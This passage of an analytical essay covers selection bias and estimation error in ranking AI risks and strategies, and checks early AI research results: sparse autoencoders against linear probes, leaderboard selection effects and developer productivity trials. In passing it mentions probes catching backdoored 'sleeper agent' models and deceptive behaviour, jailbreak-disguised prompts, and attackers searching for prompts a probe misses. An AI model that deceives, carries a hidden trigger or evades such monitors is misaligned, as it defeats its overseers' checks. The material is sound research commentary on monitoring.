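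titotal replied with a run that had an exponent of 1.5 and errors of 1.5 orders of magnitude. The most dangerous threat in it was ten million times as dangerous as the least, yet the median overestimate with these settings was still more than 100-fold. (A range that wide is unusual even with these settings. The typical range is about 20,000-fold.) The table supports titotal up to a point, because giving the threats a wider range still leaves a large overestimate if the errors stay large. The overestimate becomes modest only when the errors are small too.

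Published estimates can't show which version is right. titotal chose the minimum probability so that the top estimates would resemble published ones, at a few per cent. But if the errors are only half an order of magnitude and the minimum is one in 10,000, the top estimate is still about 3%. The true probability is then about 0.8%, so the overestimate is roughly fourfold instead of 60,000-fold.

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* notes that Ord warned readers not to take his figures as precise and said they were meant to show the right order of magnitude. If he succeeded, his errors are closer to half an order of magnitude than to two, and the correction should be small.

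The power law has little support. titotal chose it because many measures of danger, such as deaths in wars and the energy of asteroid impacts, roughly follow one, and considers it the part of the argument most likely to be wrong. Those patterns describe small and large events of the same kind, but the model applies a power law across different kinds of threat. The patterns can also fail outside the observed range. As an exercise, titotal extended the trend in deaths from more than 13,000 terrorist attacks to the whole human population and got a three in a billion chance of extinction within 50 years. If the trend line curved slightly downwards, the chance could be 1,000 times smaller.

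Another commenter objected that the model has no step in which evidence changes anyone's mind. The commenter argued that researchers of different backgrounds came to worry about AI separately, often before anyone ranked it, and that later AI models have shown some of the behaviour they feared. titotal thinks the early estimates were probably too high and that a close-knit community passed them on. Both accounts fit the history, but the commenter is right that evidence gathered after a ranking can check it, as replication checks a trial, provided that people would have accepted the evidence whether or not it supported the ranking.

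### Is disagreement a good measure of error?

The size of the errors matters most, and titotal based it on the disagreement among forecasters. The main source was a 2022 tournament in which 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) estimated risks to humanity. Among 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate.

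Economists have studied whether disagreement among forecasters is a good stand-in for uncertainty, using surveys that ask forecasters both for a prediction and for how sure they are of it. Liberty Street Economics (2015), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reviewed studies of British, American and European surveys and concluded that disagreement is a poor stand-in. Rich and colleagues likewise found almost no useful relationship between the two in the European Central Bank's survey. However, *Disagreement about Inflation Expectations* (2016), from Australia's central bank, notes that disagreement tends to rise along with other signs of economic uncertainty, such as newspaper mentions of it.

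Disagreement among forecasters can understate uncertainty because it misses errors they all share. *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement* shows that the uncertainty of a group's forecast equals the group's disagreement plus the expected variability of shocks that would affect every forecast. If ten forecasters rely on the same false assumption, they may agree closely and all be wrong.

The wording of a question can produce a shared error of this kind. When the tournament's organizers asked college graduates for percentages, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5%. When they gave similar people examples of rare events and asked for odds of "1 in X", the median was one in 15 million. At least one of these answers is wrong by a huge factor, and disagreement among people who saw the same wording wouldn't reveal the error. In a discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting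 Existential Risks”*, a member of the organizers' staff said in a personal capacity that question wording had probably affected the tournament's participants too.

Modesty can also push many people's estimates in the same direction. titotal imagines someone who knows little about supervolcanoes and gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption within 50 years, because a lower number would seem overconfident. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, so 5% is about 700 times too high.

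But disagreement among forecasters can also overstate the error in their median, which is the figure people use. A few extreme answers widen the range without moving the median much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the 38 tournament questions with known answers and found that median forecasts were considerably more accurate than individual ones.

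Forecasters had underestimated AI on those questions. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by then, while experts had given 8.6%. Both groups underestimated the speed of progress, but this doesn't show an error about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found no link between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risks, so the results don't show whose extinction estimates to trust.

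For these reasons, 60,000 is a poor guide to how much to discount a particular estimate of the risk from AI. titotal agrees that the true factor could be orders of magnitude higher or lower, and still thinks people should prepare for these threats. But the model shows that if errors are as large as the disagreement suggests, a ranking gives very little information about which threat is worst.

### Threats can't have negative probabilities

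A threat's probability stays above zero however far an evaluator discounts it, but a strategy's value can be negative because it can do harm as well as good. For example, anyone able to steer an asteroid away from the Earth might also be able to steer one towards it. titotal considers such misuse extremely unlikely, partly because it would need many conspirators and very accurate aim. Even so, the value of deflection technology is the natural risk it removes minus any risk it adds.

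Overestimating a threat can therefore make a harmful strategy look good. Suppose a strategy cuts a threat's probability by a tenth but has side effects that add a 0.01% chance of an equally bad disaster. If the threat's probability is 1%, the strategy removes a 0.1% chance of disaster, ten times as much as it adds. If the probability is really one in a million, the strategy removes a 0.00001% chance and adds 1,000 times as much.

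### Twenty strategies

The numbers in the next example are illustrative, not measurements of real AI strategies. Suppose a government compares 20 strategies on a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and harmful strategies score below 0. The strategies' true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about half do harm. The errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 2. The government chooses the strategy with the highest estimate.

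1. The variances add up to 1 + 4 = 5, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24.
2. The highest of 20 values from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best estimate therefore averages 1.87 × 2.24, or about 4.2.
3. Real differences supply one fifth of the variance, so shrinkage keeps one fifth of the estimate. The chosen strategy's true value averages about 0.84.
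4. That true value varies from one such choice to another, with a standard deviation of about 0.92. It is below zero about 18% of the time.

On average, the government will get a fifth of the benefit it expects. It has still chosen well, because a strategy picked at random would have an average value of 0 and a 50% chance of doing harm.

Now suppose the average strategy does harm, with a true value of −1. Every true value and every estimate then falls by 1. The best estimate still averages about 3.2, which looks like a clear success, but the chosen strategy's true value averages −0.16.

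| Average true value of all 20 strategies | Standard deviation of errors | Average best estimate | Average true value of chosen strategy | Chance that it does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4.2 | 0.84 | 18% |
| 0 | 4 | 7.7 | 0.45 | 32% |
| −1 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.32 | 34% |
| −1 | 2 | 3.2 | −0.16 | 57% |
| −1 | 4 | 6.7 | −0.55 | 71% |

Selection inflates the best estimate in every row, but the chosen strategy does harm on average only in the last two rows. When the average true value is 0 and all the estimates are equally noisy, larger errors shrink the expected benefit toward zero but don't make it negative. When the average is −1, the chosen strategy helps on average only if the errors are small enough for the government to find one of the few good strategies.

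A government that knew the average was −1 could protect itself by shrinking each estimate toward −1. A strategy's expected value would then be positive only if its estimate exceeded 4. The best of the 20 estimates exceeds 4 about 23% of the time, and the rest of the time the government should do nothing. A government that wrongly assumed an average of 0 would go ahead with any strategy whose estimate was positive.

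Choosing the strategy with the highest estimate can also lead to harm when some estimates have much larger errors than others, even if the average strategy on the list is worth 0. Suppose ten of the strategies are well understood, with true values averaging 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 1. The other ten are speculative, with true values averaging −1 and errors with a standard deviation of 6. Within each group, the true values again have a standard deviation of 1. A speculative strategy then has the highest estimate more than nine times in ten, and the chosen strategy's true value averages about −0.5. If the government had chosen only among the well-understood strategies, that average would have been about 2.1.

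It is hard to say which of these cases AI strategies resemble. People usually propose strategies they expect to help and drop the obviously harmful ones, which should raise the average effect. But many proposals are opposites, such as speeding up AI development and slowing it down, and if one is better than carrying on as now, the other is probably worse. That would keep the average near zero, as Simpson found for school programmes. The size of the errors probably also varies between strategies, since a requirement to report accidents is easier to assess than a plan to change the pace of a whole industry.

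## First results in AI research and their follow-ups

Arguments for AI strategies often rest on claims that researchers can test. For example, catching dangerous models by reading their internals requires a method that finds the right things inside them, and a forecast that AI will speed up AI research needs evidence that it speeds up programmers. Researchers have followed up early results on both and have also checked the scores companies advertise for their models.

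These follow-ups are well known because their results differed from the original ones, so they can't show how often early results in AI research shrink. To estimate that rate, someone would have to sample early results without regard to what happened next, as Tyner and colleagues did in social science.

### Finding readable features inside a model

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A single unit of the model, or neuron, is hard to interpret because it usually responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each pattern, called a feature, stands for one concept that a person can recognise.

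Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a tiny one-layer language model. They split 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, according to Anthropic, where they worked. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported features that were easier to interpret than those from comparable methods. It also described an "ambitious dream" called enumerative safety, in which a complete list of a model's features would guarantee that the model won't deceive people or do anything else dangerous. In May 2024 Anthropic published features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. By then, scaling up the method was one of two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

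Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers mostly judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed the model's activations from a few patterns. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that such measures are easy to improve but don't necessarily track understanding. These measures served as surrogate markers, like blood oxygen in the nitric oxide trials.

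In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried the method on the practical task of recognising when a user asks a chatbot for harmful help. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some disguised with jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safety training) that were absent from the training data. They expected a detector that used only a few features to be unaffected by irrelevant quirks of the training data, and so to work better on new prompts. They compared these detectors with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the raw activations.

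The linear probe scored a harmful prompt from the new sources above a harmless one 99.9% of the time. The best single feature did worse. Detectors that combined five or more features came close to the probe, but they lost more accuracy on the new prompts than it did. The team had predicted the opposite. Retraining the autoencoders on chatbot conversations helped but did not close the gap.

The features did help the team debug its data. One feature seemed to respond to question marks, yet it was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts because only the harmless training prompts contained questions. Fixing this also improved the linear probe's data, so the comparison somewhat understates the autoencoders' contribution. Even so, Smith and colleagues decided to deprioritize fundamental research on the method for the time being.

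Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader test on 113 datasets. For each dataset, they chose the best detector on one set of examples and measured it on another, which protects against the optimizer's curse. They did this first with only ordinary methods to choose from, then with sparse autoencoders added. Adding the autoencoders made the average result slightly worse under normal conditions and no better when training data were scarce or unbalanced. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the team recalls that promising results kept disappearing once it had built a strong baseline. The early advantages may have been real, but the methods used for comparison were weak.

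The method has since partly recovered in a narrower role. *Position* (2025) recommends it for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for, which a linear probe can't do because someone has to specify what it should detect. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 138 studies and found that the method's usefulness depends heavily on the task and on the alternative it is compared with. Removing language information with it improved multilingual search. When used to make a model reply in a chosen language, it scored 42.3 against 84.5 for a simpler technique, though the two setups also differed in other ways.

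Doubts have grown about whether sparse autoencoders find all of a model's features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested them on artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Recovery may be easier or harder in real models, but enumerative safety, which means checking all of a model's features for dangerous ones, requires close to 100%.

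How much the Google DeepMind results hurt strategies based on reading models' internals depends on what those strategies need. In a discussion of the results, the researcher Sam Marks argued that detecting harmful prompts is a poor test of whether the features are complete, because even a perfect list of features might not beat a linear probe at classifying prompts. Marks still thought that people who had hoped for an exhaustive and accurate account of a model had good reason to change their minds. He had never expected such an account, and thought that vague, approximate understanding might be almost as valuable.

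Marks also concluded that if ordinary methods can do a job that seemed to require interpretability, then interpretability as a whole is less necessary than it seemed, regardless of what happens to sparse autoencoders. The case for a guarantee based on a full list of features is therefore much weaker than it seemed in 2023, while the case for monitoring activations with little compute is stronger.

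### The baseline that held up

Early results with linear probes have held up. The technique dates from 2016, and Kantamneni and colleagues cite its use in 2024 to catch "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. Probes later did well at detecting harmful requests, and Smith and colleagues note that Apollo Research, a safety lab, found them better than sparse autoencoders at detecting deceptive behaviour.

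These follow-ups are fairly good evidence because the researchers were interested in sparse autoencoders and included the probes only for comparison, so nobody selected the experiments for their good probe results. But the 99.9% figure comes from one model and two unseen kinds of jailbreak, and an attacker could search for prompts that a particular probe misses.

### Publishing the best of 27 models

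Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes give each model a score, and companies advertise high positions on the resulting leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model there and published only the score of the one they released. The paper counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025.

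The highest of 27 noisy scores is too high on average, like the winning bid for an oil tract. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to the site to see how large the errors were. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site.

Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. Two identical copies would differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 could easily arise by chance. The best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high. The paper's simulation is a poor guide to the size of the effect, because the gain is given as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

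Arena, which operates the leaderboard, replied that the simulation depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. In its own simulation, with 50 versions and 3,000 votes, the gain was about 11 points. That result is compatible with the 22 points, because more votes make each score more precise, and a gain of 11 points from 50 versions implies a standard error of about 5. Arena added that the gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive, and that its rules let any company test several versions.

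The operators also objected, in *Feedback on Figure 7*, that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job, and that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between versions. They were right to distinguish the two. When Singh and colleagues submitted two versions that did differ, the scores were 1097 and 1059, and some of that gap may have been real. But a version that is better at winning votes is not necessarily better at anything else, and new votes on the same site can't show whether it is. Willison, a blogger who followed the dispute, complained that the operators' first reply ignored the incentive to game the system.

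Arena's operators have since adopted part of the standard remedy. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), companies may still test several versions privately, but a score from before a model's release is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This removes most of the luck from the winner's score. Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to limit the number of private versions and publish every score, but the rules as of April 2026 require neither.

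Selection inflates top scores even when no results are hidden. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the leading scores on 14 benchmarks were too high by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, tests AI on 500 software problems. Its two joint leaders had each solved 79.2%, but the corrected estimate is 78.3%. The record had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. The 13 rises totalled at least 6 points, which is too much for luck of this size to explain, so the evidence for progress over the year is much stronger than the evidence for any one claim to the lead.

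Hidden versions inflate the best score less when they share errors, as sibling models tend to do on a fixed list of questions. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 sibling models can require the same correction as only 5 to 19 unrelated models. They also examined 394 cases on another leaderboard in which one company's model ranked just above another's. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be statistically significant even if the higher-ranked company had tested only one version.

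### Do programmers work faster with AI?

The first well-known trial of AI coding help took place in May and June 2022. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, paid 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server and gave 45 of them, chosen at random, access to GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code. Among the 35 in each group who finished, those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). Most of the researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

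Later studies of more varied programmers all found smaller gains, according to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), and the largest field experiment, at three organisations, found a gain roughly half as large. A trial inside one company, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), measured a gain of about 21%.

Luck probably contributed to the first figure but doesn't seem to explain the whole drop. If we shrank it as much as the estimate from a Cochrane trial with the same P-value, it would fall to about 41%, still well above the later results. The task is a more likely reason, because writing a small program from scratch suits an AI assistant better than most of what programmers do at work.

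METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, then tested the opposite extreme. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed that it had made them faster. METR (2025) considered their misjudgement a more robust finding than the slowdown itself. (In the Copilot trial, participants had erred the other way and guessed a gain of only 35%.)

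A follow-up began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the first study (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for 47 new developers (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result was statistically significant.

METR considers these figures unreliable because the selection of developers and tasks hides a benefit instead of inflating it. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. The study therefore missed much of the work on which AI helps most. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, made this worse. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

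Better tools are probably the main reason for the change from a slowdown to a likely speed-up. The estimate for returning developers moved by 37 points, and the two confidence intervals imply a standard error of roughly 15 for that difference, so chance alone would rarely produce it. But people noticed the 2025 result because a slowdown was surprising, and regression to the mean would tend to make the next estimate more favourable even if the tools had stayed the same. The missing tasks have the opposite effect, making the later estimate less favourable. METR believes that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more.

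Other evidence doesn't settle the size of the effect. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, produced estimates of the speed-up from 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and developers. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The trial that measured a slowdown was under way in March 2025, though it measured speed rather than value. METR suspects that the highest survey answers are exaggerated. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgements, gave the lowest estimates.

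This uncertainty matters for forecasts of how quickly AI will accelerate AI research, which is one reason METR studies the question. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, which should reduce the number of missing tasks. To tell whether a later result differs because the tools improved or because the first result was inflated, a trial would also need to randomly assign the same developers to an old tool, a new one or none. This is easier in software than in medicine if companies keep their old models available, because nobody can restore the ordinary hospital care of 2001.
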